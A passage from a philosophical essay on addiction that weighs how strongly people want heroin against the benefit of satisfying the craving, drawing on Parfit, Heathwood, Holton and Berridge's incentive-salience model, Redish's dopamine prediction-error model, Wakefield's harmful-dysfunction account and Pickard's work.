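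The restriction therefore allows a desire's strength to be out of proportion to the benefit of satisfying it, provided we measure strength by choice and benefit by attraction. If a man would give up 10 units of other goods for a dose that attracts him only to degree 4, he still gains 4 from having it, so the restriction does not show that satisfying heroin cravings is worthless.

### Pleasure and things good in themselves

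Hedonists separate strength from benefit more sharply, because they hold that only pleasure is good for a person in itself and only pain is bad. If pleasure is a distinctive feeling, the morning injections bring none and so do the person no good. On their view, heroin is good for a new user to the extent that he enjoys it, and much less good for a long-term user who wants it as badly but no longer likes it much. Satisfying hunger in a famine is good for a person because eating ends great suffering and makes later pleasures possible.

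Parfit doubts that there is any such distinctive feeling. He finds no quality common to drinking when thirsty, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy. On the *preference-hedonism* he describes, an experience is good for a person to the extent that the person wants it while having it. He mentions drugs that stop people from minding their sensations without changing the sensations themselves, and we would call such drugs effective painkillers. On this version, the experience of heroin is good for the user to the extent that he wants it once the drug is in him, regardless of how strongly he craved it an hour earlier.

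On *objective list* theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities and being a good parent, and his bad things include being deceived and losing liberty. Satisfying a desire for something not on the list of goods does no good in itself, so neither the morning injections nor heroin would bring any benefit unless the list included pleasure. Heroin that damages a man's work and family life harms him even if he stops caring about them.

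Objective-list theories can imply that satisfying a craving for heroin does not benefit a person, as expected, but this depends on what people choose to put on the list. John Rawls imagined a man whose only wish is to count blades of grass, and on many lists he would gain nothing by doing so. Heathwood replies that the man's life may lack excellence without being bad for him, and that we would probably harm him by making him stop. If Heathwood is right, a list that leaves out heroin may also wrongly leave out harmless hobbies.

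Parfit ends with a theory that combines the two approaches. Perhaps it is good for a person to do worthwhile things and strongly want to do them, while either without the other has little or no value. The persecuted poet would then benefit from writing because he wants to write and writing is worth doing. Satisfying a craving for heroin would add nothing, however strong the craving, because taking heroin has no value of its own. But we would still need a way to tell what is worth wanting.

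### Relief from a need the desire created

On any plausible theory, a dose still benefits someone in withdrawal by ending nausea, pain and distress. The morning injections in Parfit's example also prevent pain, because the desire becomes very painful if it isn't satisfied within an hour. The addicted person therefore has an excellent reason to inject.

The size of this benefit depends on what we compare it with. Suppose a dependent user's well-being would be −8 without a dose and 0 with one, and would also be 0 if he had never become dependent. The dose leaves him 8 points better off than going without, but no better off than if he had never needed it. The first comparison is the right one for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient in withdrawal, but someone deciding whether to start using heroin should use the second and would be mistaken to count the relief as a gain.

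Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, asks what is bad for a person if satisfying a desire is good for them. The answer affects how much relief benefits a person. If frustration is as bad as satisfaction is good, satisfying a craving of strength 10 moves a person from −10 to +10, and half of that gain is escape from a frustration he would not have had without the craving. If frustration is bad but satisfaction only brings the person back to zero, creating a desire in order to satisfy it never benefits anyone. That view would avoid counting the morning injections as a benefit, but it would also mean that nobody gains by coming to love music.

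Hunger creates a need for relief too. A person without hunger would have no pangs for a meal to end. But if the starving woman lost her appetite and still had no food, she would die. Her hunger makes her feel a need that her body has anyway, and bread meets that need as well as ending the feeling. If the man in withdrawal lost both his craving and his physical dependence, he would have no need for heroin.

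We can therefore ask whether the thing would still do the person good if they neither desired it nor depended on it. Bread would, and so would morphine for a patient with a broken leg, because her pain does not come from wanting morphine. Heroin taken to relieve withdrawal would not. Morning coffee is somewhere in between, because a regular drinker enjoys partly the relief from mild withdrawal and partly the taste and alertness.

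The test works only for relief. Listening to Mozart might do nothing for someone who had never acquired a taste for him, but someone who has acquired it gets enjoyment she would otherwise have missed, as well as the end of a longing. Heroin may give a new user similar enjoyment. The man in the opening example is a harder case, because his withdrawal ended months ago and he expects little pleasure. Much of what he would get from a dose may be a break from wanting it, and if the craving comes back the next day, he will need another dose.

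### New desires that are easier to satisfy

If satisfying a desire is good in itself, we can benefit people either by giving them what they want or by making them want what they can easily get. Parfit's drug adds one easily satisfied desire to an otherwise unchanged life. Heathwood describes a case in which nearly all of a person's desires change. A billionaire offers you a Brand-New Life, with a city, a career and a circle of friends that do not appeal to you now. If you accept, you will never see your family or present friends again, but a pill will gradually make you want everything in the new life and stop you missing the old one. Your present life is fine but has a fair amount of frustration, and in the new life you would get far more of what you wanted.

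Very few reasonably content people would consider the offer. Yet if we judge each life by the desires the person would have in it, the new life is better. Heathwood accepts this and says he would refuse anyway. He does not think refusing would be irrational, since people may have good reasons to do something other than what is best for themselves.

One could avoid the conclusion by judging both lives by the desires you actually have. Heathwood gives two reasons against this. First, it implies that if you have no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine, it would be better for you to stick to your dull usual meal, even if you would love the new food once you tasted it. Second, the verdict would change with your choice. The Brand-New Life would have been worse for you if you refused it, but better if you accepted it, because your new desires would then be your actual ones. Parfit had noticed the same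 problem with a choice between going to a party and staying home to read *King Lear*, when a person would be glad of whichever he chose.

Perhaps satisfying a desire is good for a person only if she already has the desire or would come to have it anyway. Then neither the pill nor the morning injections could make up for a loss by creating new desires and satisfying them. But parents would also do a child no good by giving her a love of the piano, unless playing served something else she wanted or would come to want.

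Global theories are little help with the pill. The morning injections are bad for you on these theories because Parfit stipulates that you would always regret them. If a drug also removed the regret and made you prefer the addicted life as a whole, your preference in that life would conflict with your preference in the life without addiction. Parfit suggests that the much stronger preference should take priority in such conflicts. If so, a drug that made you enthusiastic enough about being addicted would be good for you.

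## Malfunction: how drugs separate wanting from benefit

If a drug made someone glad to be addicted, she would have no complaint, but many people would still object to how she came to want the drug. Most desires grow because the thing wanted has been pleasant or useful, but a drug can act directly on the part of the brain that produces wanting, whether or not the user benefits. Heroin craving may therefore be pathological because the mechanism that produces it is not working as it evolved to.

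Holton and Berridge begin their version of this idea with animals that have to learn what to eat. Rats and people eat whatever is available, so their desires have to change with experience, whereas a koala lives on a few kinds of leaf and can be born wanting them. Holton and Berridge propose that experience adjusts the strength of a desire directly, which is simpler than forming beliefs about which foods are good and wanting those foods for that reason.

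### A signal that sets desire and a signal that triggers it

Their model has two signals. When an animal eats something, a *setting signal* (their A-signal) adjusts how strongly the animal will tend to want that food in future. When the animal later meets the food, or something it associates with the food, a *trigger signal* (their B-signal) produces an actual desire at that moment. The man from the opening example has a tendency to want heroin even while he is asleep, but he feels the craving when he passes the street where he used to buy it.

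Having two signals lets an animal learn about a food it does not need yet. Suppose a thirsty rat that has had plenty of sugar tastes a sugary food with no water in it. The rat should keep looking for water, but it may need sugar next week. The setting signal can raise its tendency to want the food while the trigger signal stays off.

Holton and Berridge suggest that an animal should want each food in proportion to how good it has been on average. It need not remember every meal to work this out. If it has eaten a food n times and now eats it again, it can use this rule:

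new mean = old mean + (new value − old mean)/(n + 1)

The fraction at the end is the setting signal. Suppose a rat has eaten four berries of one kind, with an average value of 6, and the fifth is worth 11. The signal is (11 − 6)/5 = 1, so the average rises to 7 and the rat wants these berries slightly more. If the sixth is worth only 1, the signal is (1 − 7)/6 = −1, and the average returns to 6. After a hundred berries, a single good one would hardly change the average.

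Suppose a dose of heroin is worth 2 to a user every time, but the drug's chemical action adds 3 to the setting signal. The first dose produces a signal of 2 + 3 = 5. The second dose is worth exactly what the average predicts, so the signal should be zero, but the drug makes it 3 and the desire rises to 8. After ten doses the desire has reached 32, while the average value of a dose is still 2.

Holton and Berridge do not specify how the drug's effect combines with the rule, so this example assumes that each dose adds a fixed amount. If the drug instead made every dose register as worth 20, the desire would rise to 20 and stop. Either way, the user wants heroin far more than he would if the signal had tracked how much heroin benefits him.

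The setting signal also doesn't identify what caused it. The brain attaches it to whatever the animal seems to be consuming at the time, and the desire can spread to things that were nearby. Pigeons will peck at a lit piece of plastic that has come before food or water, with an eating peck if it came before food and a drinking peck if it came before water. Some cocaine users search the floor for white specks that turn out to be sugar or pebbles. Some smokers would rather puff on a cigarette without nicotine than receive nicotine through a vein.

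Holton and Berridge identify the setting signal with dopamine. They think the trigger signal probably consists of bursts of another brain chemical, glutamate, though they admit the evidence is far from overwhelming. Dopamine also seems to amplify whatever desire the trigger is currently producing, which would explain why eating one peanut leads to eating another and why a small dose of cocaine increases craving for more. The power that a reward or its cue gains in this way to attract attention and make an animal pursue it is usually called *incentive salience*.

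### Rats that want more without liking more

In *Intra-Accumbens Amphetamine Increases the Conditioned Incentive Salience of Sucrose Reward*, Wyvell and Berridge (2000) report an experiment of the kind Gibson describes, in which amphetamine made rats work harder for sugar without liking it more. They injected the amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, part of the dopamine system, and the levers delivered no sugar during the test. The cue was a 30-second light, though Holton and Berridge, like Gibson, describe a sound.

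According to Holton and Berridge, the amphetamine did not change how often the rats pressed while the cue was off. When the cue came on, undrugged rats pressed more, but drugged rats pressed over 50% more than the undrugged rats and more than four times as often as they had before the cue. The extra pressing stopped when the cue ended.

If amphetamine had simply made the rats restless, or led them to expect the sugar to taste better, they should have pressed more the whole time, not just when the cue appeared. The cue may have made them think sugar was more likely, since free sugar had followed it in training. But rats without the drug had the same training, so the amphetamine must at least have magnified the cue's effect.

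Ten days after a course of amphetamine, rats pressed twice as often during the cue as rats that had never had the drug. No amphetamine was left to raise their dopamine, so the earlier doses had apparently changed how their brains responded to cues. Researchers call this lasting change *sensitisation*, and it could explain why the man still craves heroin months after withdrawal.

Cocaine and a chemical that the brain releases under stress have similar effects. *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* describes rats that sought food more eagerly in response to a cue after a course of cocaine. They also became more likely to act from habit, and the changes lasted through tests 15 to 22 days after the last dose. A relapse that begins with a cue may therefore involve habit as well as heightened wanting. In *Nucleus accumbens corticotropin-releasing factor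 increases cue-triggered motivation for sucrose reward*, injections of the stress chemical produced much the same pattern as amphetamine, which may help explain why addicts often relapse under stress.

Liking can also survive the loss of wanting. Berridge and Robinson (1998) studied how rats with almost no dopamine react to sweet and bitter tastes. Holton and Berridge report that such rats had lost 98% of the dopamine neurons in the relevant regions and would have starved if the researchers had not fed them through a tube. Yet the rats showed normal signs of pleasure when sweet food was placed in their mouths. They could also still learn. A food they had liked came to disgust them after the researchers paired it with nausea. People with Parkinson's disease, who have low dopamine, also give sugar normal ratings for pleasantness.

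Many of these experiments used stimulants, which raise dopamine more directly than heroin does. Heroin works by reducing a chemical that inhibits dopamine release. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* collects studies of animals given morphine or heroin. In some, the drug reduced the animals' motivation for food during withdrawal and then increased it after longer abstinence, but other studies did not find this. The later increase fits the theory, but it makes it harder to use malfunction to tell cravings from ordinary appetites. If a former heroin user now wants cake more than he used to because the drug sensitised him, his desire for cake also comes partly from the malfunction.

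### Why beliefs leave the craving in place

Someone who wants to visit St Petersburg will probably want it less if she decides the city is too Western to be interesting. Her desire depends on a belief about what the visit would be like. If the man wanted heroin only because he wanted pleasure and believed heroin would give it to him, his desire would also fade once he stopped believing this.

In Holton and Berridge's model, a heroin addict wants the drug for itself. Past signals set the strength of the desire and a cue triggers it, so beliefs about pleasure or harm play no part in producing it. He can be certain that the next dose will end his marriage, but that certainty changes neither the past signals nor the cue. This explains Noggle's observation that drinkers' desire for alcohol was insulated from their knowledge that it would make them ill. An addict's desire may weaken if he stops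 using, but in the model it weakens very slowly.

Insulation alone cannot make the craving pathological, because the same system produces everyday wanting. A guest who knows that dinner is ten minutes away may still want the peanuts in front of him. Many desires also mix the two kinds. Holton and Berridge suspect that a desire for an espresso depends partly on beliefs about the coffee and partly on its cues. According to them, the malfunction in heroin addiction happens earlier, when the drug strengthens the desire more than any pleasure or other benefit would have.

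They do not conclude that the man is helpless, because in their model a craving leads to action unless self-control stops it, and self-control responds to beliefs. He will try harder to resist if he thinks that he can succeed and that quitting today matters more than quitting tomorrow. So his beliefs can affect whether he buys heroin even though they don't affect how much he wants it.

### Redish's model of a value that keeps growing

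Redish proposed a different malfunction in 2004. He started from a theory that dopamine signals how wrong the brain's predictions were. If you put money in a drinks machine and get two cans instead of one, the error is positive and you become more willing to use the machine. If you get nothing, the error is negative. If you get what you expected, the error is zero and you learn nothing, though you still enjoy the drink.

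Redish argued that an addictive drug produces dopamine by its chemical action, so the brain registers a positive error even when the drug was exactly as good as expected. His formula for the error, written δ, is

δ = max{γ^d × (R + V_next) − V_now + D, D}

Here V_now is the value the brain had placed on the person's situation, such as standing in front of a dealer. R is the reward that follows, V_next is the value of the situation after that, and γ^d shrinks both according to the delay d. D is the dopamine that comes from the drug's chemistry. The brain then adds a fraction of the error, η, to the old value:

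new V_now = old V_now + η × δ

Suppose a food and a drug each give an immediate reward of 10 with nothing afterwards. Let D be 4 for the drug and 0 for the food, and let η be one half. The food's error is 10 minus its current value. The drug's error is 14 minus its current value, but never less than 4.

| Time | Error for food | New value of food | Error for drug | New value of drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
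| 1 | 10 | 5 | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 7 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 8.75 | 4 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 9.38 | 4 | 14.5 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 9.69 | 4 | 16.5 |

The food's value levels off at 10. The drug's value rises by 2 with every further dose and reaches 206.5 after a hundred, because Redish does not let the error fall below D. If D were only added to the ordinary error, the drug's value would stop at 14, where D and the ordinary error would cancel out. A real brain presumably cannot store a value that rises forever, but Redish notes that if the brain kept the total of all values constant, the values of everything else would shrink towards zero.

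Holton and Berridge think Redish's approach makes addiction a kind of mistaken belief, in which the brain expects the drug to be more rewarding than it is. But the value in Redish's formula need not be anything the person would say he believes. Taking the drug changes that value, while learning that he will lose his job because of heroin does not. Redish can therefore also explain why the craving is insulated from the person's beliefs.

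A better way to compare the models is to change what an animal needs without giving it a chance to learn. Rats that disliked a solution as salty as the Dead Sea when they first tasted it will want it once they are short of salt, before they have tried it again. A value based on their earlier experience should still be low. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* treats this as evidence that wanting can change without new learning, but acknowledges that the rats also came to like the salt more, so the experiment does not separate wanting from liking. Even Holton and Berridge disagree about what the rats learned from the first taste. Holton is inclined to think they acquired a hidden tendency to want the solution, while Berridge thinks they learned only what it tasted like.

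### Whether a drug can surprise the brain every time

Researchers have since tested three predictions of Redish's model. One was that a trained animal should have two bursts of dopamine, one when a cue signals the drug and another when the drug arrives. With a natural reward, the second burst disappears once the animal has learned to expect the reward. Redish reports that Aragona and colleagues found both bursts in 2009, but in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, which his model had not predicted.

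Redish also predicted that every additional dose would raise the value of whatever produced it. In 2010 Marks and colleagues trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. If Redish was right, the remaining lever should have become more valuable to the rats, because even a small dose adds value, whereas it should have become less valuable if they had learned to expect the original dose. The results did not fit Redish's model.

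The last prediction was that *blocking* should not happen when the reward is an addictive drug. To see blocking with food, suppose a rat has learned that food follows a tone. A researcher then presents the tone and a light together before giving the same food. The rat learns little about the light, because it already expected the food after the tone and there is no error to learn from. With a drug whose D is 4, an error of at least 4 would always remain, so the rat should learn to value the light as well.

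Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler ran this test in 2007 and found that blocking did happen with a drug. Jaffe and colleagues wondered whether a minority of rats valued drugs too highly but could not be seen in the average result. In 2014 they tested rats with both food and nicotine. All the rats showed blocking with food, and most showed it with nicotine, but those that responded most strongly to nicotine showed no blocking with it, as Redish had predicted.

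This partly rescues the model, since most people who try drugs do not become addicted and a theory of addiction need not fit every rat. But if nicotine raises dopamine in all the rats and only some of them fail to show blocking, the drug's chemistry cannot be the whole malfunction. Something about those rats must also matter, and the formula leaves it out. Redish says no one has established that the rats that fail to show blocking are the same ones that choose cocaine over a sweet drink or cross an electrified floor to get it.

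### Gambling and other addictions without a drug

For gambling D is zero, so under Redish's 2004 formula the value of gambling should settle at its usual return, which is negative. In 2007 Redish and his colleagues proposed a different fault for gamblers. In their model, a win raises the value of gambling, but a loss makes the gambler decide that the situation was different from the one in which he won. He may tell himself that it was the wrong machine or the wrong day. Because he counts his losses separately, they do not lower the value his wins have built up. This would explain why problem gamblers often had a large early win, and why many are superstitious and explain away their losses.

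Holton and Berridge believe that gambling, shopping and internet use can also produce cravings through incentive salience. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* applies the same distinction, linking wanting to anticipating a reward and liking to evaluating the outcome. But if nothing has interfered with dopamine directly, the desire must have begun because the activity was pleasant or the brain registered some other benefit. The desire can outlast the pleasure because such desires fade slowly.

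Holton and Berridge say that the process that forms desires malfunctions in people addicted to drugs but not in people addicted to behaviours. Yet the two kinds of craving may look and feel alike. Some people with Parkinson's disease fall between these groups, because they develop addictive behaviour after taking medicine that supplements their dopamine. If malfunction makes a desire pathological, such a patient's craving to gamble might be pathological while an identical craving in someone not taking the medicine would not be.

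*Addiction beyond pharmacological effects* (Ognibene, Fiore and Gu, 2019) uses a simulation to show how something like addiction could arise without any malfunction. Artificial agents could choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of 10. After taking the larger reward, they had to find their way out of an area where moves were penalized and unpredictable, so the smaller reward was the better choice on average. The researchers counted an agent as addicted if it collected the large reward more often than the small one.

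The agents looked for the best route by trial and error, by planning ahead, or by a mix of both. Planning well required over 4,000 calculations per step. When the researchers limited agents that planned to 50 calculations per step, about half became addicted within 1,000 steps and up to 90% within 10,000. When the limit was 500, up to 20% were addicted at first and none by the end. Agents that had time to learn about the small reward before the large one appeared were also less likely to become addicted.

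The researchers designed the trap, so these results show only that such a pattern is possible. But they offer a plausible explanation of how someone whose mind was working normally could get stuck on gambling or video games through poor information and limited foresight. Early exploration mattered a lot, because agents that found the large reward before exploring the alternatives learned little about them.

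### Criticism of the dopamine models

In *Rethinking computational models of addiction*, Manu (2025) argues that models like these leave out much of what addiction involves. Redish's 2004 model assumes that a person is already taking the drug, so it does not explain why people start, perhaps to cope with trauma or loneliness. It represents drug use as learned and automatic, but many addicts plan carefully to get their drug. Rats also wait longer between lever presses when each press delivers more cocaine, whereas a theory on which larger rewards are simply more motivating predicts faster pressing.

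Manu also cites evidence that mice lacking dopamine still come to prefer cocaine. This is evidence against any theory on which dopamine is necessary for drugs to be rewarding, and she argues that the incentive-salience theory is one of these. But a drug may work through more than one system, so dopamine could still have a role in human craving. The mouse finding would not undermine Holton and Berridge's evidence that dopamine affects wanting more than liking.

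Her strongest complaint is that neither kind of model explains how people recover, often without treatment. Redish's formula allows a learned value to fall if someone performs the same action and no drug follows, but most people don't quit that way. Holton and Berridge look for an explanation outside the wanting system. They observe that most addicts stop by their mid-thirties, and suggest that this is because self-control continues to develop into the mid-twenties, families and careers become more pressing, and dopamine levels decline with age. But they concede that they cannot even begin to give a full account of how self-control and craving interact.

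Redish no longer thinks that one malfunction explains addiction. He now describes addiction as a symptom with many possible causes, including overvalued drugs, strong habits and a tendency to ignore the future. One of his examples is a teenager who takes up smoking because he wrongly thinks it will make him attractive. That is an ordinary false belief, and it would be strange to say his brain had malfunctioned.

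### Disorder as harmful dysfunction

In 1992 the philosopher of psychiatry Jerome Wakefield proposed a general account of disorder that does not depend on any particular mechanism. He argued that a condition is a disorder only if it is a *harmful dysfunction*, meaning that something in the person fails to do what natural selection shaped it to do, and that this failure is harmful by the standards of the person's society. Redish gives an example of each condition without the other. People with synaesthesia, who may see colours when they hear music, arguably have a dysfunction that does them no harm. Tribal wars do terrible harm but probably reflect human nature working as it evolved to.

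Whether heroin craving involves a dysfunction depends on how we describe the function. Pickard, in *Addiction and the Meaning of Disease*, discusses Wakefield's example of a newly hatched gosling that sees a fox before it sees its mother. Goslings attach to the first suitable moving object they see, so it follows the fox until the fox eats it. Wakefield thinks the attachment mechanism has failed, because its function is to store an image of the mother. Pickard replies that its function might equally be to store an image of something that will care for the gosling. In that case, the mechanism would not have failed if the fox had done so. And if we consider only how the mechanism works, it operated correctly even with the fox that ate the gosling.

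Whether heroin makes the setting signal malfunction also depends on what the signal's function is. Heroin makes it fail if its function is to make wanting follow benefit. But if its function is to adjust wanting in line with dopamine, it works perfectly in a heroin user and is just responding to unusual dopamine. Holton and Berridge assume the first function when they call addiction a malfunction. Their assumption is reasonable, because a system that made animals want things at random would hardly have survived, but the brain data don't require it.

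Pickard also describes a *mismatch* view, on which a person can be addicted without anything in their brain being broken. People evolved with some access to plant drugs and with protections against them, such as a dislike of bitter tastes. Injections and swallowed pills bypass the taste, and modern drugs are far stronger and easier to get. Slot machines similarly exploit a normal tendency to keep trying when rewards come unpredictably. On this view, heroin and gambling addiction can have the same explanation, but neither is a dysfunction.

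Brain scans have not yet settled whether addiction involves a malfunction. Learning of any kind changes the brain, and an unusual brain is not necessarily faulty, any more than left-handedness is a disease. Pickard accepts that the loss of brain tissue in advanced alcoholism and a greatly heightened response to drug cues might be pathological. But she asks how strong a response must be before it counts as a fault. She knew of no scanning study that had compared addicted people's dopamine release in response to drug cues with their release in response to other things that matter to them.

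### Sugar, morphine and contraception

Sugar appears to be a case of harm without dysfunction. A liking for sweet things helped our ancestors find ripe fruit, and it now leads many people to eat badly. Holton and Berridge suggest that sugar may cause addiction-like behaviour without interfering with dopamine in the way drugs do. If so, someone who ruins his health with sweets has no disorder on Wakefield's account, however much he wants to stop, and a value learner that ignored only desires caused by dysfunction would keep bringing him sweets.

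Morphine for a broken leg raises the opposite problem. Redish remarks that the brain's opioid receptors did not evolve to respond to heroin, and they did not evolve to respond to morphine either. The patient's pain is serving its evolved function of making her protect the leg, and the drug stops it. If interfering with an evolved function were enough to make something pathological, pain relief would be pathological. Wakefield's account avoids this result because the morphine helps the patient. If she craves morphine once the leg has healed, the prescription may have produced a dysfunction.

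Contraception shows even more clearly that function and benefit are different. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but a couple using contraception satisfies the desire while preventing that result. Nesse and Berridge's objection to drugs, that they give the brain a false signal of a benefit to survival or reproduction, also applies to sex with contraception. Yet few people think the couple should want sex less for that reason. The couple cares about closeness, pleasure, and not having a child they do not want.

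So a desire can be good to satisfy even when satisfying it defeats the purpose it evolved for. A desire can also work as it evolved to and still be bad to satisfy. The desire for revenge may have helped our ancestors deter their enemies, and it may be working normally in a man who wastes twenty years on a feud. Natural selection favoured traits that left more descendants, and there is no reason to expect those traits always to make a life go well.

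Wakefield can accept all this, because he requires harm as well as dysfunction. But then whether a craving counts as a disorder depends mostly on the judgment about harm, which on his account depends partly on what a society disapproves of. Redish points out that American society is changing its mind about marijuana. Legalizing marijuana should not make a person's craving for it healthier.

It also seems wrong to ignore every desire with a faulty origin. Suppose a small stroke leaves a retired accountant with a new passion for gardening, which may be stronger than any desire he has ever had. Nobody has a reason to cure him if he spends his mornings happily among his roses. But if he gardens through the night in winter, hates every minute and lets his savings run out, his family will worry because he gets so little for what he gives up, not because the desire came from brain damage.

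## Disproportion: when a desire is stronger than its benefits warrant

The gardener's family are comparing how much he gives up for gardening with how much good it does him. To make this exact, let S be the strength of a desire and B the benefit of satisfying it, measured on the same scale. We can compare them by their difference, S − B, or their ratio, S/B. A desire is disproportionate if whichever measure we use is above some threshold, which anyone using the definition has to choose.

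### Gaps and ratios

Of the four measures of strength, the amount of work a person would do to get something is the easiest to compare with its benefit. We can ask how many hours of dull work he would do for it and how many hours it is worth to him. It is much less clear how to compare a benefit with the urgency of a feeling. The figures in this table are invented.

| Desire | Strength (hours he would work for it) | Benefit (hours it is worth) | Gap | Ratio |
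|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dose of heroin | 40 | 4 | 36 | 10 |
| A weekend with his daughter | 60 | 50 | 10 | 1.2 |
| One look at his phone | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 10 |

His strongest desire is to see his daughter, but it is not disproportionate on either version unless the threshold is very low. The two versions give different results for the phone, because its ratio is as bad as heroin's but its gap is negligible. Over 500 looks, though, the gaps add up to 45 hours, so anyone who uses the gap must also say what period it covers.

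Calculating the gap between the strength of a desire and its benefit requires a shared unit, but not a true zero. Suppose the man rates the strength of his craving as 9 and the benefit of a dose as 3, on a scale from 1 to 10. The gap is 6. If we renumbered the scale from 11 to 20, his answers would be 19 and 13, and the gap would still be 6. But the ratio would fall from 3 to about 1.5, although nothing about him had changed. A meaningful ratio therefore requires a true zero on each scale, where zero means no desire at all on one and no benefit at all on the other.

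With a true zero but no shared unit, we could rank desires by ratio, such as pounds spent per point of pleasure, but we couldn't say at what ratio strength and benefit match. The ratio also fails when satisfying a desire does no good or does harm. If a dose were worth −4 hours, the ratio would be −10, lower than the ratio for seeing his daughter. The gap between strength and benefit would correctly rise to 44.

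We should also count each loss only once. If the man's 40 hours already include what he would sacrifice at work, we should not subtract the same sacrifice from the benefit of the dose. Otherwise every project that requires sacrifice will look more disproportionate than it is.

### Four benchmarks for benefit

The table leaves out what makes a dose worth four hours. One way to measure the benefit of a desire is by the pleasure the person receives. By this standard, a long-term heroin user who wants the drug as much as ever but enjoys it less has a disproportionate desire. So does a father who works nights to pay for his daughter's education, since most of the good goes to her and he may get little pleasure from it. The poet's desire to write is also disproportionate, because his enjoyment is small compared with the punishment he risks. A grieving person's desire for the dead to return is the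 most disproportionate, because the dead cannot return and so nobody can receive pleasure from it.

Perhaps we should measure a desire against the pleasure the person expects from satisfying it. The man outside his old dealer's house expects little, so his craving is still disproportionate. But a first-time user's desire for heroin would count as proportionate if he had wildly false hopes about it. The father's and the poet's desires would still be disproportionate if neither man expects much enjoyment. For grief, the result depends on whether we ask how much joy a widow would expect if her husband walked through the door, which may be immense, or how much she expects given her certainty that he never will.

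A third benchmark is the person's considered judgement of what the thing is worth, made when she is calm, informed and able to compare it with other things. This differs from endorsement, which concerns whether she wants to have the desire. Most parents think their children are worth what they give up for them, and the poet presumably thinks the same about his poems. The widow may think her longing is no stronger than her husband deserves. But if a willing addict sincerely thinks heroin is worth what he gives up for it, his desire also counts as proportionate. And a professor who loves detective novels but considers them a waste of time would have a disproportionate desire to read them, even if it did no harm.

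The last benchmark is what satisfying the desire contributes to the person's health and life as a whole. By this benchmark, the willing addict's desire can count as disproportionate. If we consider only health, so does a mother's desire to give her son a kidney. If we include relationships and achievements, her desire and the poet's can count as proportionate, but then someone has to weigh the value of a poem against years of safety.

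| Benchmark | Heroin, for a long-term user | Grief | Love of one's child | The persecuted poet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure received | Disproportionate | Disproportionate | Often disproportionate | Disproportionate |
| Pleasure expected | Disproportionate if he expects little | Depends on the question | Often disproportionate | Disproportionate |
| Considered judgement | Disproportionate unless he is a willing addict | Usually proportionate | Proportionate | Proportionate |
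| Health and life as a whole | Usually disproportionate | Disproportionate, since nothing can satisfy it | Depends on whether relationships count | Depends on whether achievement counts |

Grief is a problem for most of these benchmarks because they count only the good of satisfying a desire. Someone might reply that having the desire is itself good, since missing a dead husband is part of having loved him. That is plausible, but it changes the definition, and a heroin user could say something similar about his own longing.

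Considered judgement gives the best results on these cases, but it relies on the person's judgement being sound and leaves open why a desire should match that judgement.

### Whether a desire's strength can be wrong

Philosophers say that beliefs and desires have different *directions of fit*, because a belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is for the world to match it. Someone who believes it is raining when it is dry is mistaken, but someone who wants rain when it is dry is not. A sceptic can conclude that no desire has a correct strength. Wanting heroin enough to give up 40 hours for it would then be no more mistaken than wanting it enough to give up four, and it would make no sense to ask how strong a desire its benefits warrant.

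One reply appeals only to the person's other aims. The man in the opening example wants to keep his marriage and his job, and his craving is so strong that he will probably lose both. We can call it too strong given what else he wants, without claiming that heroin has some correct value. But the poet also wants safety and a quiet life, and writing threatens both. If a conflict with other desires were enough, his desire to write would be too strong as well. To avoid that conclusion, we have to ask which aim he would put first on reflection, and then we are relying on considered judgement again.

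The appeal to other aims also allows for people whose aims fit well with taking drugs. *Addiction is puzzling. Scientists are trying to understand why* (Pickard, 2026) discusses Keith Richards of the Rolling Stones, who said that he never had a problem with drugs, only with the police. Richards took several drugs daily and was at times physically dependent on heroin. He admitted that drugs sometimes harmed his work and relationships, but thought they also greatly improved both. He could afford pure drugs and excellent medical care, so he avoided some of the harms that other users face. Pickard takes him to mean that drugs were worth it by his own values. She also asks whether he was in denial, which we cannot settle just by asking him whether he had a problem.

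Gregory, in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, rejects the sceptic's contrast between beliefs and desires. He argues that to want to do something is to believe that one has a reason to do it, where a reason is anything that counts in favour of doing it. Such a state can have both directions of fit, since it responds to evidence and can also move a person to act. Ordinary desires seem to respond to evidence. Gregory saw a thrilling trailer for *Conan the Barbarian*, but friends had told him the film was terrible, so he did not much want to see it. If he is right, a desire can be too strong in the way a belief can be false, because the reasons are weaker than the person thinks.

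This seems not to fit addiction, where people crave things they see little reason to have. Gregory imagines Amy, who has used heroin for years and craves it strongly while believing she has very little reason to take it. He suggests that her desire may be weak but motivate her far more than it should. Or a more primitive drive may be moving her, or both may be at work alongside a genuine desire to avoid withdrawal. On this account, Amy's motivation is out of proportion rather than her desire. That changes little here, because she is still moved much more than she thinks she has reason to be.

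But Gregory needs a way to tell a weak desire with strong motivation from a strong desire. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon describes a man who keeps looking eagerly at computer advertisements although he thinks he has no reason to buy a computer. Gregory replies that the man does see some reason, but that his desire is weak however often it comes to mind, so he is unlikely to buy one. By that standard, Amy's desire for heroin is strong, because she buys it. Gregory says that motivation is only sometimes a guide to desire, but he does not explain how to tell when it is.

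*What is Wrong with Addiction* (2015) answers the sceptic more directly. Clinical criteria, it argues, do not easily separate addictions from appetites or from passions such as parenting or a serious hobby. It holds that the simplest explanation of the difference is that addicts *misvalue* something and are wrong to act as they do. Acting on impulse reinforces this mistake, which is why the mistake resists contrary evidence.

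The misvaluation account can explain why a devoted mother is not an addict, even if she gives up as much as an addict does, since she is right about how much her child matters. It can also apply to a willing addict who has no complaint about his life. But it needs a standard of value independent of the person's own opinion, and the officials who punished the poet could have said that he misvalued poetry. Resistance to evidence is easier to observe than misvaluation but cannot replace it as a criterion, because a mother's love may also survive any amount of evidence about her child's faults.

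### What drugs do for the people who take them

We need to know what someone gets from a drug before deciding that he overvalues it. Pickard argues that people crave drugs for at least three kinds of reason, which can overlap.

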